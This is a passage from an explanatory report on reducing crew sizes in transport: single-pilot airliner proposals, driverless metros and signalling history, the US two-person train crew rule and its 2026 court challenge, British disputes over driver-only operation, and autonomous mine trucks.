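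Supporters see single-pilot airliners as continuing a long decline in crew size. Joe Houghton, an Airbus training executive, called the change "the next logical step" in 2018. *Going It Alone* (Werfelman, 2018) reports that he imagined one pilot in the centre of the cockpit and first officers on the ground, each watching six to ten flights. He expected the change to depend largely on public attitudes. According to AviTrader, EASA's Andrea Boiardi thought the Airbus A350, and perhaps the Boeing 787 and 777X, could suit solo flying in cruise because they exceed minimum safety standards.

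Some of the technology already works. Airbus has tested automatic takeoffs guided by cameras, and several small aircraft can land themselves in an emergency. Pilots have to set up an ordinary airliner autoland, but an emergency system chooses an airport and flies there by itself after a passenger presses a button or the pilot appears unable to fly. In December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with Garmin's emergency system landed itself near Denver after losing cabin pressure. Its two pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system on.

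That is encouraging, but a King Air is a small turboprop. An airliner would have to do the same at large airports, with hundreds of people on board and possibly with other equipment broken. Satellite navigation can also be jammed, or spoofed with false signals that give the aircraft the wrong position.

Supporters also point out that pilots contribute to many accidents, including about a third of those on the 1981 Task Force's list. But such lists leave out the accidents that pilots prevented. Removing one of two pilots also leaves nobody to catch the other's mistakes, so the argument supports fully automatic aircraft better than single-pilot ones.

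### The pilots' unions and their figures

Pilot unions argue that a second pilot shares the work, catches mistakes and can take over. ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) calls extended minimum crew operations single-pilot operations in practice and warns that they would set a precedent for removing the second pilot altogether. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where commercial pressure led to bad design and certification decisions. Unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, so pointing to either side's interests doesn't show who is right.

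ALPA also claims in its foreword that pilots manage malfunctions on 20% of normal flights, that 99.9994% of these malfunctions don't lead to an accident, and that a team of at least two pilots prevented an accident in some 50 million events. It cites no source for these figures.

The success rate could have been calculated from a count of accidents and an estimated number of malfunctions, without anyone counting 50 million rescues. If a fifth of flights have a malfunction, 50 million malfunctions would take about 250 million flights, or roughly seven or eight years of world airline traffic. The remaining 0.0006% of the 50 million is 300 accidents. ALPA itself notes that no safety reporting system records how often pilots intervene with automation.

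The larger problem is that the figures don't show what would have happened with one pilot. Many malfunctions are minor enough for one person to handle, or even ignore until landing. If one in 10,000 of the 50 million events needed a second pilot to avoid an accident, the second pilot prevented 5,000 accidents, but if only one in a million did, the number is 50. ALPA's figures are compatible with both. The diversion mistake in the simulator is better evidence for having two pilots.

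### Germanwings

On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit, probably to use the toilet. The first officer, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. Lubitz was severely mentally ill and had hidden it from his employer.

Opponents of smaller crews see the 2015 Germanwings crash as a warning about leaving anyone alone at the controls. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, needed only a few minutes to crash the plane deliberately, whereas extended minimum crew operations would regularly leave one pilot alone for more than two hours. Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. It relaxed the advice in 2016 and let airlines assess the risk themselves.

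Supporters of automation argue instead that the aircraft was working properly and the pilot was the danger, so a computer that kept it from hitting a mountain, or a ground controller who could take over, might have saved everyone. But a system that can overrule a murderous pilot can also overrule a sane one because of a bad sensor, and hackers could attack a link that lets the ground take control. The crash supports having a second pilot in the cockpit and automatic protection against terrain, but it gives little support to leaving one pilot alone before that protection exists.

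### Where the rules stood in late 2026

None of the 12 new rulemaking tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) is about smaller crews. One would bring the warning systems of older large aircraft closer to current standards, which helps a crew of two. However, EASA is preparing for more automation and moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, says projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly, which tests advanced cockpit automation, may stay at the research stage for years.

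In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) explains that the FAA had found falsified training records, and that these jets had accidents at about twice the rate of similar Citations approved for one pilot.

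In that comparison, the FAA counted accidents per aircraft rather than per flight hour, according to AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*, so jets that flew twice as much could look twice as dangerous. Both groups flew with one pilot, so the difference may reflect the aircraft or the poor training and can't show how much a second pilot would have improved safety. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, said he was open to restoring the exemptions with extra training and modified aircraft, but only if the result was at least as safe.

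The European study's consultation group included the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, the UN agency for aviation), the FAA, Airbus and the pilots' unions, according to *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025). The unions have since urged EASA and ICAO to take the findings into account in their decisions.

Houghton had expected cargo aircraft to be the first to fly with fewer pilots, since they have no passengers to reassure. In 2018 the US House of Representatives voted for research into cargo aircraft with one pilot and remote help, but after pilots' unions objected, Congress left the provision out of the final law. In a trial in late 2023, Reliable Robotics, a California company, flew a Cessna Caravan, a small single-engine cargo aircraft, with nobody on board and a remote pilot supervising. A large freighter can still crash into a city, and if its only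 pilot fell asleep in cruise, there would be no cabin crew to check on the pilot.

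## How signalling made driverless metros possible

A train driver has less to do than a pilot. The rails do the steering, and a train in trouble can usually stop. The hard part is knowing when to stop, because trains take a long time to do it:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

At 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, a driver who reacts in two seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 240 metres to stop, 40 while reacting and 200 while braking. In a curving tunnel, the driver may see less than half that far. Railways therefore built signalling systems to tell drivers whether the track ahead was clear. By the time computers could drive trains, these systems already determined whether a train could safely proceed, which had been the driver's most important safety decision.

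### Blocks, interlocking and train protection

Signalling divides a line into blocks and allows only one train into each at a time. At first, signallers kept track of trains by telegraphing each other. In 1872 the American engineer William Robinson patented the track circuit, which detects trains automatically. A small current runs along the rails to a relay, a switch that stays closed while the current reaches it. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay opens and the signal turns red. A flat battery or a broken wire also turns the signal red, so most faults stop trains.

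Junctions need interlocking, which prevents a signaller from setting two routes that conflict. Suppose lines A and B merge. The signal on line A can clear only if the points are locked in position for A, the signal on B is red and the block beyond the junction is empty. In the mechanical systems that John Saxby patented in Britain in 1856, pulling one lever slid metal bars that held the conflicting levers in place. Relays later did the same job electrically, and computers began to replace them in the 1980s. Britain made block working and interlocking compulsory on passenger lines in 1889, after runaway carriages hit a following train near Armagh and killed about 80 people.

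Railways added automatic train protection, their equivalent of a chemical plant's automatic trip, because drivers can miss red signals. The London Underground and the New York subway used a metal arm that rose beside the track at a red signal and struck a valve on any passing train, applying the brakes. Newer systems continuously compare the train's speed with the distance it has left to stop, and apply the brakes if the driver has not braked in time.

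These safeguards can still fail. In June 2009 a faulty track circuit in Washington, DC, stopped detecting a stationary metro train, and the automatic controls drove the next train towards it. The driver braked when she saw it, but she could not see far enough ahead to stop in time, and nine people died, including her. Washington returned to manual driving for about 15 years, although the fault lay in detecting trains rather than in driving them. The accident is poor evidence that a person in the cab can make up for bad signalling.

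### From signal boxes to control centres

Signallers once moved points and signals with rods and wires, which worked only over short distances, so Britain had more than 10,000 signal boxes at the peak. Electric controls let each signaller cover a larger area. In the 2010s Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's tracks, began moving the work of about 800 remaining boxes into roughly a dozen control centres.

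Much of the routine work in signalling is now automatic. Automatic route setting compares each train's position with the timetable and requests the route the train needs. The interlocking checks every request, whether it comes from a computer or a signaller, so a bad request usually causes a delay instead of a collision. Engineers therefore didn't have to prove that the route-setting software was as safe as the interlocking before using the software to replace signallers.

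Signallers still decide which late train goes first, where to turn a train back and when track workers can safely go onto the line. They also authorise drivers to pass a signal that has failed at red. This bypasses the interlocking, so a mistake can still cause a crash. Such decisions are rarer on a metro line, where every train makes the same stops in the same order. A few controllers can run the whole line while also watching its power supply, ventilation and cameras.

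### The grades of automation

Railways use five grades of automation (GoA) to describe how much of the driver's job a machine does. The *World Report on Metro Automation* (2018), from the international public transport association UITP, sets out the top four. The lowest grade, GoA0, is driving on sight without automatic protection, and covers most street trams.

| Grade | Who drives | Who or what watches the track | Who closes the doors | Who handles an emergency |
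|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver, on sight | Driver | Driver or conductor | Driver |
| GoA1 | Driver, with automatic protection | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | Computer | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | Computer | Barriers and sensors | Attendant | Attendant |
| GoA4 | Computer | Barriers and sensors | Computer | Computer and control centre |

London's Victoria line, which opened in 1968, was an early GoA2 line. The driver closed the doors and pressed two buttons, and the train drove itself to the next station. Other Underground trains of the time also had a guard, who worked the doors. The Victoria line's driver had enough spare attention to take over that job, so automatic driving removed the guard's post first.

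The Docklands Light Railway in London has run at GoA3 since 1987. An attendant closes the doors, checks tickets and can drive from a panel at the front if the automation fails. The metro in Lille, in northern France, opened at GoA4 in 1983, with platform doors and no staff on board. Kobe, in Japan, had opened its smaller Port Liner in 1981, although Lille's is often called the first driverless metro. UITP's count of automated lines starts at about the time the Port Liner opened.

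UITP's table lists disruption handling at GoA4 as "automatic", which overstates the automation. Automated systems can hold trains back or reroute them, but people in the control centre talk to passengers, and staff have to travel to a train that won't move. The grades also don't specify how many staff are on board. New York's L line runs at GoA2 but has a crew of two, because a conductor works the doors.

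### Why a metro could lose its driver

Metro trains run on their own track, with no level crossings. They are usually alike and brake in the same way, so the computer doesn't have to allow for the differences between a heavy freight train and an express. Platforms are the main place where people can get onto the track, whereas mainline railways have far more places where something can get in the way. In 2018, 77% of stations on fully automated metro lines had platform doors, and the others relied on sensors that detect people on the track.

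Removing drivers can also improve the service. Suppose a line has to carry 6,000 passengers an hour in each direction and a round trip takes an hour. It could run 10 trains of 600 passengers, one every six minutes, or 30 trains of 200 passengers, one every two minutes. The shorter trains cut the average wait from three minutes to one and need platforms only a third as long. But if each train has a driver, the more frequent service needs three times as many drivers on duty. Lille's driverless metro used short trains that could run about a minute apart.

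Stopping makes a train safe after most faults, but not when it is on fire in a tunnel. Controllers normally try to get a burning train to the next station, where people can leave quickly. If it can't get there, they must cut power to the live rail, direct the smoke away with fans and tell passengers which way to walk. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study from the international arm of the Paris metro's operator, warns that incidents can escalate faster if passengers feel that nobody is looking after them. A driverless line therefore needs loudspeakers that keep working and staff who can reach the train quickly.

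A driver on board doesn't guarantee a good evacuation. In 2003 an arsonist set fire to a metro train in Daegu, South Korea. A second train pulled in beside it and lost power, and its driver left with the key while passengers were still behind closed doors. The fires killed 192 people. Controllers had let the second train enter the station, and the carriages burned easily. Having drivers on board did not by itself fix either problem.

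Driverless lines also need someone to drive when the automation breaks. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an employee was manually driving an empty, faulty train when it hit an automatic train head-on, injuring more than 200 people.

### How far driverless metros have spread

At the end of 2018, 42 cities had 64 fully automated lines with 1,026 km of track, or 7% of the world's metro length. UITP counts only lines designed to run with no staff on board, but includes monorails and other small systems whose trains can carry at least 100 people. About a quarter of the automated track used trains that hold fewer than 300 passengers.

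UITP expected the total length of automated metro lines to triple by 2023. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*, which summarises a later study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger, gives 1,686 km for 2023, about 9% of all metro lines. Only about a third of the growth that UITP expected had happened, though this is a rough estimate because the two studies may count lines differently. RATP Dev's more recent total is over 2,300 km, including about 1,000 km in China.

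Nearly all automated metro track is on lines built for driverless trains. In 2018, UITP expected conversions of existing lines to provide less than 7% of new automated track over the following decade, because engineers have to replace the signalling while the line keeps running. Airliners also lost the flight engineer mostly through new designs.

RATP Dev repeats UITP's estimates that full automation reduces operating costs by 15% to 30% and energy use by up to 15%. These are industry figures, and RATP Dev sells its services as an operator of automated lines. Some of the savings don't depend on removing the driver. For instance, trains with drivers can also recover energy from braking.

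### Paris paid for the change and protected the drivers

Line 1 of the Paris metro opened in 1900 and was one of the city's busiest lines when its operator, RATP, decided to convert it to driverless operation (GoA4). RATP had run line 14 without drivers since 1998, so the technology had already been tested in Paris. RATP added platform doors, new signalling and 49 new trains while line 1 stayed open. The first driverless trains ran in November 2011 alongside trains with drivers, and the conversion finished at the end of 2012. It cost roughly €600 million, including the trains.

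RATP negotiated with its drivers before the change to driverless trains and promised that nobody would lose their job. Many moved to other lines, and some became supervisors. RATP could keep the promise because more than a dozen other lines still needed drivers, and normal retirements kept opening up posts. The promise will be harder to repeat as RATP converts more lines. Line 4 was the next to be converted, and driverless trains began running there in 2022.

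The shortest interval between trains on line 1 of the Paris metro fell from 105 seconds to 85, which raised the maximum from about 34 trains an hour to 42. The drivers' unions also lost some of their power to stop service. During the pension strikes of December 2019, the driverless lines 1 and 14 kept running while most of the metro shut down or ran only at rush hour.

### London automated the driving and kept the driver

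London introduced automatic driving early, on the Victoria line, and later added it to several other lines, but every Underground train still has a driver. In 2012 Boris Johnson, then the mayor, wanted driverless trains within a decade. The drivers' unions threatened to strike over it.

Besides strikes, cost and tunnel design were obstacles to driverless trains on the London Underground. An internal Transport for London analysis, leaked in 2020, estimated that converting the network would cost about £7 billion and be poor value. Assuming round figures of 3,500 drivers and £80,000 a year for each, dismissing every driver would save £280 million a year. At that rate, recovering the cost would take 25 years, before counting interest or pay for any attendants who replaced the drivers. Many of the deep tunnels are barely wider than the trains and have no walkway, so in an evacuation passengers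 have to leave through the end of the train and walk along the track, which is harder to manage without staff on board.

London had also already gained much of the benefit while keeping its drivers. Since 2017 the Victoria line has run up to 36 trains an hour, or one every 100 seconds. Paris line 1 can run more, but most of the improvement in London came from new signalling and trains. Removing the drivers as well would add less than it did on a line that changed all three at once.

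### New York kept the conductor

In New York, the debate is over whether subway trains need a second crew member. Most carry an operator, who drives, and a conductor, who works the doors. Marron Institute's *Transit Costs Project Questions Two-Person Crews on NYC Subways* reports that a survey of more than 400 lines in 36 cities found that fewer than 6.25% used two-person crews. New York has run some trains without conductors for years, and the airport line to JFK has no crew.

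The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the New York subway, keeps both an operator and a conductor because of the length of its trains and support for conductors from riders and elected officials, according to an MTA report quoted in Streetsblog NYC's *The Price Is Wrong* (2022). The operator has to know that every door is clear, which is difficult when a full-length train stretches about 180 metres behind. But cameras can show the doors, and the union says the MTA has been installing equipment for one-person operation on major lines.

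Andrew Rein of the Citizens Budget Commission, a fiscal watchdog, estimated that one-person crews could save over $440 million a year as conductors retired or changed jobs, the Marron Institute reports. *MTA Board Testimony on OPTO* (2025), from Reinvent Albany, a group that opposes mandatory conductors, says it would cost $10 million a year to add conductors to the trains that already run without them.

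State legislators had introduced bills to require conductors in every session since 2009. One passed in 2025 and would have ended most of the existing one-person service, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December. "OPTO [one-person train operation] is safe", she wrote in her message, according to Streetsblog's *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains*.

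The legislature tried again with *Senate Bill S9586A* (New York State Senate, 2026), which exempts trains where one-person operation is already allowed, so it would change little in current service but would stop the MTA from extending the practice. The bill's main reason for keeping conductors is the need for trained people in an emergency, and it mentions the attacks of September 11, 2001. It also claims that each rush-hour train carries over 10,000 passengers, which is several times what a subway train can hold.

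Hochul opposed this bill too, but both houses had passed it by August 2026. Once the legislature sends her a bill from that session, she has until the end of the year to act on it (National Law Review, *Governor Hochul Re-Elected*, 2026).

The Transport Workers Union, which represents New York City's subway crews, argues that riders want conductors. Its *Keep Conductors on New York City's Subway Trains* (2026) describes a poll of 1,517 riders in the region, in which 87% supported a law requiring two-person crews but only 61% opposed moving to one-person crews. So at least 26% supported the law without opposing one-person crews, which suggests that many riders like having a conductor but don't feel strongly about it.

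Most conductors kept their posts despite the veto of the first bill, because the union's contract protects them. In an earlier round of bargaining, the MTA asked to run trains without conductors and the union refused, according to TWU Local 100's *Leadership Discusses Record-High $870 Million Contract With Members Across the Transit System*. A law would spare the union from defending the conductor's post every few years, as ALPA had to defend the flight engineer's. The contract expired in May 2026, and in November the executive committee of the union's New York branch rejected a tentative replacement. The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee* (2026) attributes the rejection to tougher penalties for absenteeism.

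## Why most mainline trains still carry crews

Driverless metros run trains that are similar to one another, on track that the public can't easily reach, with staff a few minutes away. Mainline railways rarely have these advantages. Their trains cross public roads, share track with slower or faster traffic, and can break down many miles from the nearest mechanic. Most mainline trains still have a driver, and many have a second person on board, whose job has been much more disputed than the driver's.

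### What makes a main line harder

Mainline trains need a long distance to stop. By the formula used for metro trains, an express at 200 km/h braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 2.3 km, and a freight train at 80 km/h braking at 0.25 m/s² needs about 1 km. A driver who sees a car stuck on a level crossing can therefore seldom stop in time. This weakens the case for keeping a driver as a lookout, but drivers also sound the horn, reduce the speed of a collision, and report flooding or fallen trees before the next train arrives. Without a driver, the train would need sensors to do this work, or the railway would have to fence its track and replace its level crossings with bridges.

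Mixed traffic makes automatic driving more expensive because the track and every automatically driven train need compatible equipment, and those trains may belong to a dozen companies. AT&T had a similar problem when it connected automatic exchanges to manual ones, but it owned most of both. Thameslink, a busy commuter railway, has used automatic driving through central London since 2018. Its drivers stay in the cab and drive the rest of the route themselves.

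A stopped train isn't always safe. It can block a road that an ambulance needs, and on a slope it can roll away if its brakes lose air. Some American freight trains are now nearly three miles long. If something breaks at the back, a person walking from the front at two miles an hour needs almost an hour and a half to reach it.

The second person does much of this work on American freight trains:

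| Post | Main work |
|---|---|
| Driver, called a locomotive engineer in the US | Controls speed and brakes, obeys signals, sounds the horn |
| US freight conductor | Leads the crew, keeps track of the cars and cargo, talks to dispatchers, deals with breakdowns, sets hand brakes |
| British guard | Closes the doors on many trains, checks that the train can leave, helps passengers, checks tickets, leads an evacuation |

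American railroads have installed positive train control, which automatically prevents most collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed and movements into track work zones. It mainly guards against the engineer's mistakes. The federal regulator identified eight safety functions that conductors perform and the system does not.

### A driverless railway with one owner

Long, heavy trains can run without anyone on board. The mining company Rio Tinto operates such trains in the Pilbara, a remote iron-ore region of Western Australia. Its system, AutoHaul, made its first driverless delivery in July 2018 and was in full operation by the end of that year. It runs about 200 locomotives on more than 1,700 km of track. A typical train is 2.4 km long and carries about 28,000 tonnes of ore. Controllers supervise the trains from Perth, about 1,500 km away.

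Rio Tinto owns the mines, the trains and the track, and operates the ports, so it could change all of them together. Its ore trains make similar journeys and carry no passengers. The railway crosses few public roads, and the company fitted the crossings with cameras and other protection.

Drivers were also unusually expensive to use there. A round trip averaged about 800 km and took about 40 hours, including loading and unloading, so trains had to stop to change drivers. Rio Tinto's vehicles covered about 1.5 million km a year taking drivers to and from their trains.

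Even so, AutoHaul cost about $940 million, up from an original budget of $518 million, and took about three years longer than planned. Spread over 20 years at 8% interest, $940 million is about $96 million a year, enough to employ 480 drivers at an assumed $200,000 each. To recover its investment, Rio Tinto therefore probably needed to move more ore with the same trains as well as save wages.

The Pilbara's accidents don't show whether a driver makes these trains safer. In November 2018, a driver on BHP's neighbouring railway left the cab to inspect a loaded ore train, which then ran away for 92 km until controllers deliberately derailed it. In May 2024, a driverless Rio Tinto train hit broken-down wagons on the track. Nobody was hurt in either accident.

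### Lac-Mégantic

In the United States, the main dispute is about the second crew member rather than the driver. The Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) describes how technology helped railroads reduce the typical crew from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. Some smaller railroads later went down to one. No federal rule set a minimum, and regulators paid little attention to crew size until a disaster in Canada.

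On the night of July 5, 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set the hand brakes on the five locomotives and two other vehicles, and left one locomotive running to supply the air brakes. After he left for a hotel, that locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut down its engine, air slowly leaked from the brakes, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

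Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that seven hand brakes were too few to hold the train. The engineer had tested them while the locomotives' air brakes were still on, so the test couldn't show whether the hand brakes would hold by themselves. The board criticised how the railway had introduced one-person crews and the government's weak oversight of the change, but it could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the accident.

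That finding doesn't settle whether a second crew member would have prevented the accident. That person might have noticed the faulty test or set more brakes. But two people trained by the same railway might have made the same mistake, and both would probably have been at the hotel when the fire started. Within weeks, Canada nevertheless required at least two people on trains carrying dangerous goods in tank cars.

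### The American rule and its reversals

The US regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), moved more slowly. In August 2013 it asked an advisory committee of railroads, unions and others to study crew size, but the committee's working group could not agree on any recommendations.

In 2016 the FRA proposed requiring two people on most trains, but admitted it had no reliable statistics showing whether one-person crews were more or less safe. Its two main examples were Lac-Mégantic and a December 2013 accident at Casselton, North Dakota, where an oil train hit a derailed grain train. Crew members at Casselton helped keep the oil fire from getting worse, and the FRA thought one person could not have done as much.

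The agency withdrew the proposal in 2019, under a new administration. It now said that its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe, and that good emergency planning could have produced the same response at Casselton with a one-person crew. It also tried to stop states from setting their own minimum crew sizes. In Previsich and Pierce (2019), *FRA just reduced the prospects of a safer railroad industry*, the presidents of the two main train crew unions objected that the FRA had ignored its own research on how crew members help each other.

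The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the withdrawal in 2021. It held that the Federal Railroad Administration had in effect authorised one-person crews nationwide without addressing the safety concerns people had raised. The agency started again, and in April 2024 it issued *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, which made two-person crews the default.

A railroad can still use one person, but what it has to do first depends on its size and cargo:

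| Operation | Requirement for a one-person crew |
|---|---|
| Smaller railroad that had already used one-person crews for two years | Notify the FRA, adopt safety rules and fit an alerter |
| Smaller railroad starting one-person crews without hazardous cargo | The same |
| One of the largest freight railroads, or any railroad newly carrying hazardous cargo with one person | Get the FRA's approval first, and report safety data every year |

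An alerter sounds an alarm if the engineer does nothing for too long, then applies the brakes if the engineer still doesn't respond. The Federal Railroad Administration's two-crewmember rule exempts some remote-controlled train movements. Kaplan Kirsch's *FRA Issues Final Two Crewmember Rule*, a law firm's summary, lists further exceptions for certain urban rapid transit lines and for passenger trains with approved emergency plans, so the rule applies mainly to freight.

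### "As safe or safer"

To get approval, a railroad has to show that its one-person operation would be "as safe or safer" than the same operation with two people. European regulators want a similar standard, an equivalent level of safety, for airliners with fewer pilots. The FRA first proposed a looser test, that the operation be "consistent with railroad safety", but changed it to give applicants a clearer baseline.

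The railroad has to list the hazards of removing the second person, estimate the risk from each and explain how it would reduce that risk. If the conductor is the only person who can secure a train after a breakdown, for example, the railroad might station someone in a truck along the route. The FRA then takes public comments for 60 days and normally decides within 120 days of receiving the application.

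A railroad could seldom meet this test with accident records alone, because major rail accidents, like airline crashes, are too rare. It therefore has to rely on a risk assessment, and the FRA can reject the assumptions behind it. The large railroads told the Eleventh Circuit that the standard was "virtually impossible to satisfy". The majority replied that the railroads had offered no evidence for this. But their complaint has some support, because the FRA's lawyer had said at the hearing that the agency expected two-person crews to remain the general rule.

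### How the agency could act without the data

Six railroads and two trade groups sued to overturn the rule. On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. The law lets the FRA issue safety rules "as necessary", and the railroads argued that a rule unsupported by accident data could not be necessary. The majority read those words as giving the agency discretion over when to regulate. Judge Robin Rosenbaum quoted an earlier ruling by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee". She wrote that agencies can act on research, experience and reasonable predictions as well as accident data.

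The court considered whether the FRA had acted reasonably, not whether two-person crews are safer. The agency gave four main reasons of varying strength.

Longer trains and more human error were among the reasons. The rate of accidents caused by human factors rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. But the largest railroads' mainline trains already had at least two crew members, so the increase is little evidence of what happens when one is removed. If anything, it shows that a second person doesn't prevent many of these accidents.

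The FRA also relied on six research reports about how crews work together. They explain how a conductor can catch an engineer's mistake or share the work when something unusual happens, but they did not measure accident rates for one-person and two-person crews.

The agency had another reason for caution because positive train control was fairly new and sometimes failed. This is a better argument for delaying smaller crews than for requiring two people indefinitely.

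The fourth reason was testimony from people who had worked on trains. One former engineer said that when his horn and bell failed with a young child on the track, the conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive and got the child's attention. Others described conductors who separated a stopped train to let an ambulance through. These accounts are good evidence that a second person sometimes saves lives, but not of how often. More than 98% of about 13,500 public comments supported the rule, and people with such a story had more reason to write than people without one.

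Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, partly because she thought the FRA had reached opposite conclusions in 2019 and 2024 from largely the same evidence without properly explaining why. For instance, the agency cited growing train length as a recent change, but its source was a 2019 study with data only up to 2017. The majority answered that the 2019 decision no longer counted as agency policy because the Ninth Circuit had struck it down, and that the FRA had explained itself adequately anyway.

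Her other objection was to the FRA's estimate that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. The estimate covered paperwork, alerters and administration but not the wages railroads could have saved with smaller crews. If the rule stopped railroads from removing 1,000 conductors who cost $120,000 a year each, they would lose $120 million in savings every year. The majority considered such losses speculative because the FRA might approve one-person crews. According to its *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)*, the agency had also relied on its low estimate to dismiss a warning that the rule would push freight onto trucks. If the true cost were much higher, that warning would be worth reconsidering, since trucks may be the less safe way to move freight.

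Railroad groups have asked all the Eleventh Circuit's active judges to rehear the case, according to Curley (2026), in *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*. No ruling on the request had been reported by early October 2026.

### What the unions gained from a safety rule

The largest railroads were not using one-person crews before the rule. Vantuono, in *FRA Crew Size Rule*, a critical article in the trade magazine *Railway Age*, attributes this to their labour agreements. So the rule did not immediately add anyone to their trains, but it moved the question of crew size from bargaining, where unions had to defend two-person crews, to a safety regulator.

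The FRA's rule helps the unions because contracts expire, and a railroad can then offer higher pay in exchange for a smaller crew. Some members may want to accept, but under the rule the railroad also has to satisfy the FRA. The Association of American Railroads (2024) complained that the agency was "upending the collective bargaining process" and said that no evidence connected crew size to safety.

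The unions' interest in jobs helps explain why they kept pressing for a rule when the accident data were so thin, though it doesn't make their safety argument wrong. Reuters' *Les compagnies ferroviaires américaines de fret voient leur recours rejeté* also places the rule in a period of closer attention to rail safety after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. The accident increased public support for railroad regulation, but the train had three people on board and derailed because a wheel bearing overheated, so it was not evidence about one-person crews.

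### Britain's fight over the doors

British unions also fought to keep a second person on trains, mainly through strikes. In driver-only operation, the driver also closes the doors, usually with the help of cameras. British Rail introduced it between Bedford and London in the early 1980s, and by 2016 about a third of the country's passenger services used it.

That year Southern, which runs trains between London and the south coast, decided to extend it. Its guards would become "on-board supervisors", who would help passengers but no longer work the doors. The company said most trains would still have a second person. But a train could now run without one, so Southern would no longer have to cancel a train when its supervisor was missing, and a strike by supervisors could not stop the service.

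The RMT, the guards' union, began striking in April 2016. It argued that a driver looking at small screens could miss someone caught in the doors, and that passengers needed a trained person in an emergency. Disabled passengers also worried about arriving at an unstaffed station with nobody on the train to help them off. Southern replied that other railways had used driver-only trains safely for decades and that supervisors would have more time for passengers.

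Individual accidents supported both sides. In 2015 a driver-only train at Hayes and Harlington, in west London, dragged a passenger along the platform after her hand got trapped in a door. Guards can see the platform directly, but in 2011 a guard at James Street station in Liverpool signalled for a train to leave while a 16-year-old girl was leaning against it. She died, and a court convicted him of manslaughter.

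The safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reported on Southern's plans in January 2017. It found that drivers could safely work the doors if the company had suitable equipment, proper procedures and competent staff, and it recommended improvements, including better lighting at some stations and checks on the camera images. The regulator mainly examined how trains leave stations, so its finding did not show that a second person had no value. But the report gave the unions no safety ruling that could block the plan.

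Southern's trains still had drivers, and when members of ASLEF, the drivers' union, went on strike in December 2016, the company could run almost no trains. The guards' strikes had been much less effective, and became even less so as drivers took over operating the doors. Southern could also endure a long dispute more easily than most companies because, under its contract, the government received the fares and bore much of the loss when trains didn't run.

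ASLEF's members rejected two proposed settlements before accepting a third in November 2017, with 79% in favour. Drivers got a 28.5% pay rise over five years and agreed to operate the doors. Southern promised a second person on the affected trains except in defined exceptional circumstances. The RMT was not part of the deal and held more strikes in 2018, but it could not restore the guards' control of the doors.

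Several other British railways settled their disputes by keeping a guard on every train. In December 2022, employers included more driver-only operation in a national pay offer, which the RMT union rejected.

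## How ownership and bargaining shaped automation in mines and ports

Dockworkers and mine truck drivers both move heavy loads along short, repeated routes, but mining companies have taken drivers out of large fleets with little resistance, while ports have automated slowly and only after a good deal of bargaining. Dockworkers can hold up the cargo of everyone who ships through a port by going on strike. British train drivers had the same kind of power on a smaller scale, and could demand a lot in return for taking over the doors because Southern could not run trains without them. Mine truck drivers have usually had less bargaining power, and they work for companies that own the roads as well as the trucks.

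### How a mine truck drives itself

In an open-pit mine, haul trucks carry rock from an excavator to a crusher or a dump, then go back for more. The largest carry over 300 tonnes.

An autonomous truck finds its position with a satellite receiver and with sensors that track its movement between readings. A fixed station on the site corrects the satellite position to an accuracy of well under a metre. Staff map the roads by driving a survey vehicle along their edges, and they update the map as the pit changes shape. A central computer gives each truck a destination and a route. As the truck moves, the computer reserves the stretch of road just ahead of it so that no other autonomous truck can enter.

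The map can't include a rock that fell off the previous truck. Trucks detect such obstacles with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and stop until a person has checked. They also stop if they lose their radio link. A stopped truck is safe, but a loaded one may slide a long way on a wet ramp before it stops.

People still work among the autonomous trucks. Someone usually drives the excavator and marks where each truck should back in for loading. Graders, water carts and pickups carry transmitters so that the computer can track them and keep the trucks clear. Staff can draw an exclusion zone on the map, for example around a broken-down vehicle, and the computer routes trucks around it. Workers in the area carry a button that stops the trucks near them.

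Controllers supervise the trucks from a remote operations centre, such as the one in Perth from which Rio Tinto also runs its driverless trains. They reassign trucks and deal with any that stop, while technicians in the pit do the manual work.

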